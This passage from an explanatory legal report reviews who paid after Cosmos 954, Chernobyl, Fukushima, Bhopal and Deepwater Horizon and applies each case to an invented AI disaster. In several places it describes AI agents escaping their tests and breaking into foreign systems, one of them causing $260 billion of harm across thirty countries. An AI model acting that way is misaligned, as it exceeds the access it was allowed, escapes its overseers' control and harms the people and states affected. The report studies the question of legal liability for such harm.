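According to *After the Fall*, an analysis of the Canadian claim in the *McGill Law Journal*, Canada asked only for the extra costs of the operation. It left out interest and the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Negotiations began almost a year after Canada presented its claim, and the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite.

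That was about half of the claim:

3,000,000 / 6,041,175 ≈ 50%

The payment was 21% of the operation's cost. The protocol contains no admission of fault and does not mention the convention. *After the Fall* notes that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability either.

Canada had almost every advantage a state claimant could want. It knew whose satellite had fallen, absolute liability meant it did not have to prove carelessness, and the Soviet Union could easily pay. But the amount still had to be negotiated, and Canada waited more than three years for half of a modest claim. It could have asked for a claims commission under the convention, but the commission's award would have been binding only if both states had agreed to that.

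### From the Trail award to due diligence

No treaty like the Space Liability Convention covers AI, so a state injured by a foreign AI system would have to rely on the general duty that grew out of the Trail award. The International Court of Justice stated this duty more broadly in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment, and it treated this as a duty of due diligence.

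Meanwhile the International Law Commission was trying to decide who should pay when nobody had broken the law. Its work on state responsibility, which led to the Articles of 2001, dealt only with wrongful acts. A dam or chemical plant can be lawful and carefully run and still injure people across a border, so in 1978 the Commission took up such accidents as a separate subject. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work from 1997 to 2006, recounts the dispute that followed.

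One of his predecessors, Julio Barbosa, at first wanted the state itself to be strictly liable. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the state should be liable only if it had failed in due diligence, while the operator would be liable even without wrongdoing. Governments also disagreed about companies that a host state could not really control. Developing countries objected that they often had no way of knowing the risks of plants run by foreign multinationals. Barbosa first suggested holding a state accountable only if it knew of the dangerous activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries.

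A similar question will arise over AI. A government that hosts a data centre rented by a foreign developer may know almost nothing about what runs there, while the developer's home state can at least demand answers from the developer.

The International Law Commission eventually divided the subject in two. According to the preamble to its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". Under the articles, a state should require advance authorisation for risky activities, have the danger assessed, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". They would probably apply to an AI system that made a chemical plant explode near a border, but it is much less clear whether they would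 apply to one that erased bank records.

Five years later, the International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* addressed compensation. Under the principles, each state should make the operator, or another suitable party, liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or similar security. Where appropriate, the state should also require an industry-wide fund. If the victims would still go without adequate compensation, the state where the activity took place should ensure that "additional financial resources" are available. In the invented case, State X should therefore find more money once Firm A's had run out, even if State X had done nothing wrong. It could raise that money through a levy on the industry instead of using taxpayers' money.

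The principles would fit AI awkwardly in one respect, because they define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident happens. That points to Firm B, which deployed the agent, although the flaw might lie in Firm A's model.

Neither text is a binding treaty. According to Pemmaraju, the UN General Assembly only "took note" of each. The 2001 text carries more weight where it restates customary international law, and the International Court of Justice has drawn on the Commission's commentary to it. The 2006 principles are mostly recommendations, so State X could decline to top up the compensation without breaking the law.

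### The climate opinion of 2025

The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the fullest recent statement of the duty in July 2025, when it answered questions from the General Assembly about what states owe one another over climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May, in *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, describes them as highly persuasive and expects this one to be especially influential because it was unanimous.

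The Court traced the duty to prevent harm back to the Trail award and rejected the argument that it covers only pollution passing directly from one state to another. Due diligence requires a state to pass appropriate rules and enforce them. The care required depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm, the available science and technology, and the state's own capabilities. A wealthy state with a strong administration must do more than a poor one. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, and a state that disregards plausible indications of a risk fails in its duty.

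Some states had argued that they could not be held responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied that due diligence requires a state to regulate private companies. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, so the company's conduct does not have to be attributed to it. By the same reasoning, State X could be responsible for having no rule on the testing or release of agents like Firm A's.

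According to the International Court of Justice, a state can be responsible for a breach without proof that it caused damage, but a claimant that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the claimant's loss. For climate change, this means showing that warming caused an event such as a flood, and then how much of the damage is due to a given state's wrongful conduct. The Court accepted neither the view of some states that particular damage cannot be connected to a particular state's emissions, nor the view of others that courts should presume the connection. Other contributing causes do not release a state from paying. Where the amount is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a single overall sum within the range that the evidence supports.

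AI harm would in one way be easier to trace than climate damage, because a single system may have caused it, while every country emits greenhouse gases. But scientists can estimate each state's emissions from public data, whereas the evidence about an AI system may consist of logs that one company controls.

### The case for an existing duty to regulate AI

Some lawyers think that states are already obliged to regulate AI's worst risks. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue this for the risk of human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on its probability but hold that the probability is not zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. Since they regard this as a general principle of international law, they read it into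 the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

Both legal steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, so they would help Americans complain about American regulation of AI more than they would help Australians do so.

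The climate opinion offers a stronger basis for a claim. States must prevent significant harm abroad, taking more care when the danger is greater, and must regulate private companies. The Court also treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a claimant need not first establish that precaution is an independent rule. A home state is ignoring a plausible risk if it knows, as the United States now does, that its companies' agents have escaped from tests and broken into foreign systems, and still requires no safety testing or reporting.

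This version also has a gap, because the 2025 opinion is about the environment, which does not ordinarily include computer networks. The 1949 ruling on Albania is broad enough to cover them, but governments disagree about whether it creates a binding duty in cyberspace. The United Kingdom stated in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish one.

### Standard, result and jurisdiction

Even if the duty exists, nobody has settled how much care it requires for AI. The Court could be strict about the climate because it regarded the risk as "indisputably established" and relied on decades of reports from a scientific panel whose findings governments approve. No scientific source on AI is as authoritative. Sayapin argues that due diligence must be "reformulated" as a continuous duty to anticipate risks, with mandatory assessments of high-impact AI systems, which suggests that the present duty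 does not clearly require this.

The objection is weaker when a state has done nothing at all. Courts decide what is reasonable on the facts of each case and can take non-binding technical standards into account, so a claimant need not point to an agreed international code. A state would struggle to defend having no assessment of any kind after a series of known escapes. The uncertainty mainly protects states that have some rules, but ones that critics consider too weak.

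A more damaging objection is that due diligence is a duty of conduct, not of result. A state that takes the measures it reasonably can has complied, even if the catastrophe happens anyway. Suppose State X licenses AI developers, inspects their tests and requires them to report escapes, but Firm A's agent gets out through a flaw nobody knew about. State X has committed no wrong, so the thirty injured countries have no claim against it for the $260 billion that Firm A cannot pay. The Soviet Union could not have avoided liability for Cosmos 954 by showing that it had taken reasonable measures.

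If State X had been careless, the injured countries would still have to connect its carelessness to their losses. Imagine that it never required developers to report escapes. Experts might estimate an 80% chance that Firm A would have obeyed a reporting rule, a 60% chance that the regulator would then have acted, and a 70% chance that its action would have prevented the disaster. The chance that the rule would have worked is

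0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

The Court has not expressed its causation test as a percentage, but a claim for the full loss would look weak on those figures. The countries might still win a ruling that State X had broken its duty and must now regulate, because such a ruling does not require proof of damage.

An injured state would first need a court that could hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, through a general declaration, a treaty clause or a special agreement. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China has none in force. Both can still consent by treaty or for a particular dispute, but neither has agreed in advance to answer there for failing to regulate AI. The United States obtained its award over the smelter only because Canada had signed the Ottawa convention,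 and that dispute was between close neighbours over a few hundred thousand dollars. A home state facing thirty claimants and a $300 billion loss would have much less reason to sign a similar agreement.

The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the home state's consent, as it did on climate change. An opinion on AI could set out what care governments owe one another and strengthen an injured state's position in negotiations. But in its 2025 climate opinion, the Court declined to decide whether any particular state had broken its obligations, and it awarded no compensation.

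## Chernobyl and the treaties on nuclear accidents

Five years after the Soviet Union settled with Canada over Cosmos 954, an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine did far more damage in far more countries. This time the Soviet Union refused to pay any foreign victim. The accident led governments to overhaul the treaties on who pays after a nuclear accident, and several proposals would copy that system for AI.

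### Who caused the accident

Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, during a test involving one of its turbine generators. *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 legal study by Linda Malone, reports that on Monday a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant and then found high readings at monitoring stations across the country. Stichting Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, records that Moscow denied the accident, then admitted it six hours later without saying how bad the damage was.

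Technical attribution therefore took less than three days. Fallout travels on the wind, and its mixture of radioactive elements shows whether it came from a reactor or a bomb, so foreign scientists could work out roughly where to look without Soviet help. Legal attribution was not a serious obstacle either, since a Soviet ministry ran the plant.

It took much longer to explain why the reactor exploded. At a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body for nuclear energy, in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists described an unlikely combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. The IAEA's expert group found this account plausible and relied on it in a report that the agency circulated in September with *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering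 International, many commentators then blamed reckless behaviour in the control room. The Soviet scientists had disclosed only some of the reactor's design problems. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noticed that steam bubbles in this type of reactor could make its power surge.

They had left out a flaw in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow it down. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore increase the reactor's power. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the same expert group judged that this was probably the last step before the explosion. Soviet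 engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983 and announced that they would restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but they never did.

The experts also withdrew several accusations against the staff. No rule had forbidden running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts, or running all eight main pumps at once, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. They still criticised the operators for changing the test plan on the spot and going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov (1991), who had been the senior officer on duty and had served four years in prison, blamed the design entirely in *How it was*. The experts' view is more convincing, because the staff did put the reactor into a dangerous state, but the people who knew how dangerous it was had not made sure the staff understood.

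In the invented AI case, early investigators might likewise blame Firm B's staff for misusing the agent if only Firm A understood the flaw in its model.

### The loss and who bore it

The accident killed 31 people in its immediate aftermath, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 from their homes in the first weeks. Julia Schwartz, then head of legal affairs at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, wrote in 2006 that no precise figure for the cost existed but that estimates had reached hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. Ukraine, Belarus and Russia bore most of the cost. Belarus alone spent more than $13 billion between 1991 and 2003, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. In 1991 this spending took up 22.3% of its national budget.

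The losses elsewhere were much smaller and fell mainly on farmers. Governments banned the sale of contaminated milk, vegetables and meat, and foreign buyers stopped importing food from the region. Malone reports that Italian farmers claimed to be losing $3.3 million a day in May 1986, and that West Germany thought its damage might run into billions.

Since the Soviet Union would not pay, other governments compensated their own citizens. Germany's atomic energy law entitles victims to federal compensation when a foreign operator and its state do not pay, and about 300,000 people applied. By 2010 Germany had spent about €238 million, including about €425,000 in 2009 for hunters whose game was too radioactive, according to The Local's *Germany still paying for Chernobyl fallout* (2010). In Britain, the prime minister told Parliament in 1991 that the country had received no compensation for the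 accident, and a minister later said that it had paid its sheep farmers £12,096,842 by January 1996, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament.

### Why no government brought a claim

No country took the Soviet Union to an international court over Chernobyl, although many claims seemed likely at first. West Germany demanded payment, the European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate farmers, and the US state of Oregon said it would bill Moscow for $73,000. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730.

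A state that wanted to sue the Soviet Union over Chernobyl would have had trouble finding a court. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the treaties on nuclear liability and had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Lawyers interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* saw the lack of a treaty as a crucial difference from the Trail and Cosmos 954 cases. Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that the Soviet Union had broken a duty to warn other countries, which follows from the 1949 judgment against Albania. She may well have been right, but a claimant would still have needed a court and would have had to show what harm an earlier warning would have prevented.

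Proof of illness was a further difficulty. The Chernobyl Forum, in *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), a study by UN agencies and the three most affected countries, expected about 2,200 deaths from radiation among some 200,000 emergency and recovery workers. Suppose that a quarter of the 200,000 would have died of cancer anyway. If all the extra deaths were from cancer, the chance that radiation caused any one worker's fatal cancer would be

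2,200 / (50,000 + 2,200) ≈ 4%.

A court that required causation to be more likely than not would reject every one of these claims if it knew nothing more about each person, even though the accident had killed thousands. Claims from people in Bavaria or Scotland would have been weaker still, because they had received much smaller doses than the workers. Childhood thyroid cancer was an exception, because it is normally rare and increased sharply in the contaminated regions.

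Farmers could prove their losses more easily. But they had lost sales partly because their own governments had banned their food, and the Soviet Union could have argued that the bans were stricter than necessary.

Other governments also had reason to fear the precedent a claim would set. Britain's agriculture minister said in 1986 that the government was considering a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain. Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden all ran nuclear reactors, so each could one day have faced a similar claim over an accident of its own. It is uncertain how much this risk influenced them in private, since the minister was talking about acid rain, not reactors.

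Governments agreed on warnings much more easily than on compensation. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state that has an accident to tell the countries it may affect, directly or through the IAEA, when and where it happened and what they need to know to protect people. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer writing in the same volume as Schwartz, notes that 62 states negotiated it in about a month, with the help of earlier drafts. The convention required little of them. The treaties on compensation took eleven years to revise in one case and eighteen in another, and the later revision did not take effect until 2022.

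### How the nuclear liability system works

The nuclear liability system dates from the 1950s, when several governments wanted private companies to build reactors. Companies feared claims that could bankrupt them, and governments doubted that ordinary law would protect victims. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Western European countries adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. In 1963 the IAEA's members adopted the Vienna Convention, which takes the same approach and is open to countries everywhere.

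Suppose a faulty valve causes a leak at a plant in country P, and the fallout ruins a farm in country Q. Both countries belong to the same treaty.

1. **Strict liability.** The farmer need only show that the leak caused the damage. There are few exceptions, the main one being war.
2. **Channelling.** The plant's operator is the only company that owes the farmer anything, even if the valve's manufacturer was at fault. The farmer need not discover who made the mistake, and the manufacturer need not buy its own insurance against a nuclear disaster.
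3. **A liability cap.** The operator owes no more than a fixed total for the whole accident. Schwartz calls this the "quid pro quo" for strict liability and channelling.
4. **Compulsory insurance.** The operator must hold insurance or another guarantee up to the cap. In practice the amount that insurers would cover largely determined the cap.
5. **A single court.** All claims go to the courts of country P, whose judgments the other member states must enforce. Without this rule, courts in several countries might each award the full amount of the cap.
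6. **Public money.** If the losses exceed the operator's share, country P adds money, and under some treaties the other member states contribute too.

The treaties also set a time limit on claims, originally ten years. The revised versions allow thirty years for death and injury because cancers may appear decades after exposure. Insurers warned that they would be reluctant to cover so long a period.

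The American system differs in some details. A victim may sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. Strict liability applies only if the regulator declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Most importantly, the extra money comes from the rest of the industry. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, explains that each plant site carries $500 million of insurance, and that after a larger accident the owners of all 95 covered reactors would have to pay up to $158 million per reactor:

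$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge could raise this to about $16.3 billion, which explains why the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* gives a figure of more than $16 billion. The owners would pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the whole sum would take more than six years to arrive.

The table compares the main schemes. The Vienna amounts are in a currency unit of the International Monetary Fund, so the dollar figures are approximate.

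| Scheme | Operator's own share | Further money |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, revised 1997 | At least $400 million, half of which the state may provide | Contributions from other countries, if the state has joined a separate treaty |
| Paris Convention and its supplement, revised 2004 | At least €700 million | €500 million from the state, then €300 million from all members |
| Price-Anderson Act | $500 million | About $15 billion from reactor owners |
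| Japan's 1961 law | No cap, but only ¥120 billion of guaranteed cover per site | State aid |

None of these amounts is close to the loss from Chernobyl, and the sums available in 1986 were far lower, which Froggatt and Carroll call "woefully low". The Vienna Convention then required only $5 million from the operator, at 1963 gold values, or roughly $50 million by 2006. Even if the Soviet Union had joined the convention, Bavarian and British farmers would have received nothing, because it did not cover damage in countries outside it and Yugoslavia was its only European member in 1986. This is why governments linked the two treaties in 1988 and extended the Vienna Convention in 1997 to damage almost anywhere.

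The cap has attracted the most criticism because it leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above it. West Germany abolished its cap in 1985, and Japan, Switzerland and Austria do not have one. Austria also rejected channelling and lets its own courts hear claims over fallout from abroad. Even without a cap, victims can collect only what the operator owns, and the accident may have destroyed the operator's most valuable asset.

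Under this system, victims must still prove that radiation made them ill. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, residents spent years trying to do so, and American courts eventually rejected their claims.

The treaties do not make clear whether a plant's home state owes more if the compensation money runs out. Suttenberg (2016) imagines an accident at a privately owned French plant that contaminates Germany's Black Forest and costs more to clean up than the operator can pay. Suttenberg thinks a German claim against France should succeed, but only after years of complicated proceedings.

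### When the loss exceeded the operator's means

An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) strictly and exclusively liable, without limit. The law excuses an operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply that exception.

By February 2021 TEPCO had paid about ¥9.7 trillion, then worth roughly $92 billion, to evacuees, businesses and others. The guaranteed cover for the plant was ¥120 billion, about 1% of that. The whole American pool of $15.5 billion would have covered 17%. Although TEPCO remained the only party liable by law, it could pay only because the state created a corporation that passed it public money. TEPCO and other Japanese nuclear companies are supposed to repay that money over decades, largely out of their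 customers' bills. In 2012 the state also took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares.

The victims received compensation much sooner than they would have through the courts. A government committee set guidelines for standard losses, such as the cost of living away from home, and a public mediation centre dealt with disputes. The centre could not force TEPCO to accept its proposals, and the arrangement worked less well after 2014, when TEPCO began to refuse some of them, including one for more than 15,000 residents of the town of Namie.

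Japan's Supreme Court required TEPCO, but not the government, to pay damages for the Fukushima accident. In March 2022 it let stand awards against the company of about ¥1.4 billion to some 3,700 people, more than the official guidelines had given them. In June 2022 it ruled that the state did not owe them damages. The residents argued that the regulator should have ordered TEPCO to prepare for a large tsunami after experts warned of one in 2002. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to match the predicted wave, and that the real one was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway. One judge dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight.

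A state that neglected to regulate an AI developer could likewise argue that any tests it might reasonably have required would have missed the flaw. Drawing on the dissent, one could reply that a careful regulator would have required more than one kind of protection.

TEPCO's former managers also escaped liability in the end. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit, far more than they could afford. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and in June an appeal court overturned the order to pay.

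Japan belonged to no nuclear liability treaty at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, so foreign courts had no obligation to send claims there. American sailors who had helped with the relief effort sued TEPCO in California, saying that radiation had made them ill. In 2020 an American appeal court upheld the dismissal of their case, which left them to claim in Japan. In 2015 Japan joined a treaty that gives exclusive jurisdiction to the courts of the country where an accident happens.

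### The funds for oil tanker spills

The system for oil tankers relies less on public money. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967, governments agreed on a treaty that makes the shipowner strictly liable, up to a cap that depends on the ship's size, and requires the owner to carry insurance. A second treaty created an international fund to pay losses above the cap. Under the current versions, the two treaties together provide up to about $280 million per spill, and countries that join a supplementary fund can claim up to about $1 billion.

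The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Each pays according to the amount it receives, whether or not it was involved in the spill. This suits the industry because importers benefit from cheap transport by sea and can spread the cost over many cargoes.

The fund can also pay when nobody knows which ship was responsible, as long as the claimant shows the oil came from a tanker. It agreed to do so after tar washed up on Israel's beaches in 2021. A similar AI fund could compensate hospitals before investigators identify the developer, if it was already clear that an AI agent had caused the harm.

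The funds are capped too. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the treaties capped total compensation at about €171.5 million, while Spanish courts later put the losses at well over €1 billion. Governments were already planning the supplementary fund, which they adopted in 2003. The treaties do not cover offshore wells, so they did not apply to the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

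### What nuclear power has and AI lacks

A nuclear plant's fixed location determines which state licenses it, which court hears the claims and which government adds public money. An AI agent has no fixed location, and if its developer has released the model for anyone to download, copies may be running in places no regulator knows about.

Nuclear plants have few operators, all licensed. Channelling liability to the operator works because everyone knows before an accident who the operator is and can check its insurance. Few companies build the most capable AI models, but many businesses deploy them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia builds on an American model. A patient who receives dangerous advice can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Channelling all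 liability to the local company would give the patient a clear defendant with little money, while channelling it to the developer would put the cost on a company that may not know the chatbot exists.

Scientists can measure and map the fallout from a reactor accident and estimate the risk at each dose, even when they cannot say which cancers it caused. Treaties can therefore list the kinds of damage that count, and Japan could write standard guidelines for evacuees. Tran argues that a general-purpose technology like AI can cause many unrelated kinds of harm, from defamation to the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers still limit their cover for reactors after decades of experience with them. For an AI catastrophe, they would have to price an event that has never happened and whose victims might be hospital patients or bank customers.

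## Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon, where companies paid

The nuclear treaties settle in advance which company pays and which court decides. After most other industrial disasters, victims have to fight over both, and the result can affect their compensation more than the amount of harm they suffered. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American company Union Carbide paid $470 million. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig off Louisiana, killed eleven workers and caused a vast oil spill. BP, the British oil company in charge of the well, put its costs at more than $60 billion.

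### The leak at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a factory in Bhopal and drifted into the crowded settlements beside it. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL). Union Carbide Corporation of New York owned 50.9% of UCIL's shares, and Indian investors held most of the rest.

Nobody counted the dead at Bhopal reliably in the first days. In 1986 a judge in New York cited estimates of up to 2,100, and in 1989 India's Supreme Court assumed about 3,000. Official records now list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Victims' groups and Amnesty International have put the toll above 20,000 by including later deaths from gas-related illness. As with the Chernobyl cancers, doctors can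 seldom prove that the gas killed a particular person years afterward, so the official figure is probably too low and the higher ones are hard to check.

Water had entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and set off a runaway reaction. Indian investigators suspected that it had leaked in while workers were washing out nearby pipes. Union Carbide argued that an unhappy employee had deliberately connected a hose to the tank, and consultants it had hired supported this theory in 1988. No court tested the theory, because the compensation case settled before trial. Sabotage would explain only how the reaction started. Staff had shut down the tank's refrigeration, and the flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. An AI developer could likewise blame a catastrophe on a malicious user, and a claimant could reply that a careful company prepares for sabotage.

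### Why an American court sent the case to India

American lawyers filed the first suit within a week of the disaster. Krishnan's *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (2020) counts 145 cases, which the federal courts combined before Judge John Keenan in New York. In 1985 India passed a law giving its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued in New York too. Union Carbide asked Keenan to dismiss all the cases under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a court in another country could hear more conveniently.

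Each side then argued against its apparent interest. Union Carbide praised India's courts, while lawyers for the victims and the Indian government maintained that those courts could not handle the case. Their expert pointed out that India had 10.5 judges per million people, against 107 in the United States, and that Indian rules gave claimants much less access to a defendant's documents.

Judge Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York sided with the company in June 1986. His opinion, *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986), follows the steps the U.S. Supreme Court had laid down.

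1. **Is the foreign court adequate?** The threshold is low. A less generous law does not matter unless it amounts to "no remedy at all".
2. **Where are the evidence and witnesses?** Union Carbide named 193 employees whom investigators would need to interview, all of them Indian. The victims' lawyers replied that the basic design had come from America. Keenan accepted the company's account that UCIL and Indian contractors had done the detailed design, and that the last American employee had left in 1982.
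3. **Which country has the greater interest?** Indian agencies had licensed and inspected the plant, so Keenan thought that Indian courts should judge whether the rules were good enough.

He also gave the victims' choice of court less weight because they were foreigners. He wrote that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism".

That last argument is weak, since India's own government had asked him to hear the case. The point about witnesses is stronger, but the choice of court affected more than convenience. An American jury might have awarded far larger sums, and American lawyers would have worked for a share of them.

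Keenan's three conditions required Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of India's courts, pay any Indian judgment that met minimal standards of due process, and disclose evidence under the broad American rules. In 1987 an appeal court kept only the first, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The judges thought the promise to pay was unnecessary because New York law already treated most foreign money judgments as conclusive. They also thought it unfair to make one side disclose more than the other. Victims of an AI system would badly need the American disclosure rules, because the developer would usually hold the decisive records.

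### The settlement and the refusal to reopen it

India then sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In 1987 the local judge ordered the company to make an interim payment of 3.5 billion rupees, which a higher court reduced to 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed to India's Supreme Court, which encouraged them to negotiate. In February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, 14% of the claim, in return for an end to all civil and criminal proceedings, and it paid on time.

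The judges later explained that they had accepted so little because victims needed money urgently and UCIL's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the settlement's exchange rate. India would have had to enforce any larger judgment in the United States, where Union Carbide could have objected that India's rule of absolute liability, which went further than American strict liability, denied it due process. The judges in Delhi worried about this despite the New York law that had reassured the appeal court in 1987.

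By October 2022 India counted 573,485 victims, so the settlement came to

$470 million / 573,485 ≈ $820 each.

Victims received more than that because the fund earned interest and the rupee fell against the dollar. The authorities paid a little over 30 billion rupees, an average of about 53,000 per victim, or very roughly $1,200 at 2004 exchange rates. The 1989 calculation allowed about 233,000 rupees (then about $15,000) for each death.

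India's Supreme Court restored the criminal cases in 1991. Police had arrested Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, when he flew to Bhopal days after the leak, but he left the country on bail and never returned for trial. The United States refused to extradite him, and he died in 2014. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former UCIL officials, all Indian, of causing death by negligence. It sentenced them to two years in prison but released them on bail.

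Later that year India asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more, because the settlement was based on wrong numbers. The 1989 estimates assumed 50,000 minor injuries, but the authorities had since recognised 527,894. India sought more than $1 billion, and The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that the state government and victims' groups argued for $8.1 billion.

In March 2023, the Supreme Court of India refused the government's request to reopen the settlement with Union Carbide (*Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors*, 2023). The judges reasoned that a court must either uphold a settlement or set it aside, and can set it aside only for fraud, which the government had not alleged. If the settlement were set aside, Union Carbide could ask for its money back with interest. The judges also blamed the government. In 1991 the court had made the government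 responsible for any shortfall and told it to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later, but it never bought the insurance. It had also opposed the victims' own attempts to reopen the settlement.

The court added that the fund had produced a surplus, and cited an official finding that victims had received nearly six times what motor accident claims would have brought. But the surplus shows only that the money covered the amounts Indian officials chose to award, not that the victims recovered their losses.

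By then Union Carbide belonged to Dow, another American chemical company. Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* argues that the company had no connection with the leak, since it became a shareholder only in 2001, and that Indian courts have no jurisdiction over it because it does no business directly in India. The judges did not need to decide the point. An AI developer could likewise be acquired while its victims were still in court.

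### Eight weeks to a $20 billion fund

The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. On 16 June, with the well still leaking, President Obama and his officials met BP's leaders at the White House for four hours, and BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for victims. The Associated Press (2010) reported that BP did so under White House pressure. PBS's *BP, Obama Agree on $20 Billion Fund for Oil Leak Claims* (2010) reported that BP would suspend its dividend and sell $10 billion of assets to pay for the fund.

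No court had found BP liable. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, BP would pay $5 billion a year into a fund and set aside American assets worth $20 billion as security. An independent administrator would decide claims from individuals and businesses. His decisions would bind BP, but claimants who disliked them could still sue. The fund was "neither a floor nor a ceiling" on what BP owed.

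American law appeared to let BP pay far less. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the company that leases an offshore site strictly liable for a spill. At the time, the company had to pay the full cost of removing the oil, but its liability for other damages was capped at $75 million. BP promised the White House that it would not use the cap.

BP might have lost the cap anyway. The act removes it if the company, or a contractor working for it, caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. In 2014 the trial judge, Carl Barbier, reversed his earlier ruling and held that the failure of the cement that should have sealed the well could count as such a breach. The cap also did not limit the government's civil penalties for pollution. These exceptions make the cap much weaker than those in the nuclear treaties.

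BP (2016) estimated the total cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. The $17.6 billion difference (29%) was tax that BP no longer had to pay, so the public bore part of the cost. The largest single item was a settlement worth more than $20 billion, which BP reached with the federal government and five states in 2015 (U.S. Department of the Interior, *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, 2015). BP is still paying, and its finance chief told investors that it paid another $1.2 billion in 2025 (MarketBeat, *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*).

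### How the judge divided the fault

BP had hired Transocean to drill the well with its rig and Halliburton to supply the cement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Judge Carl Barbier weighed how serious each company's mistakes were and what part they had played in the disaster.

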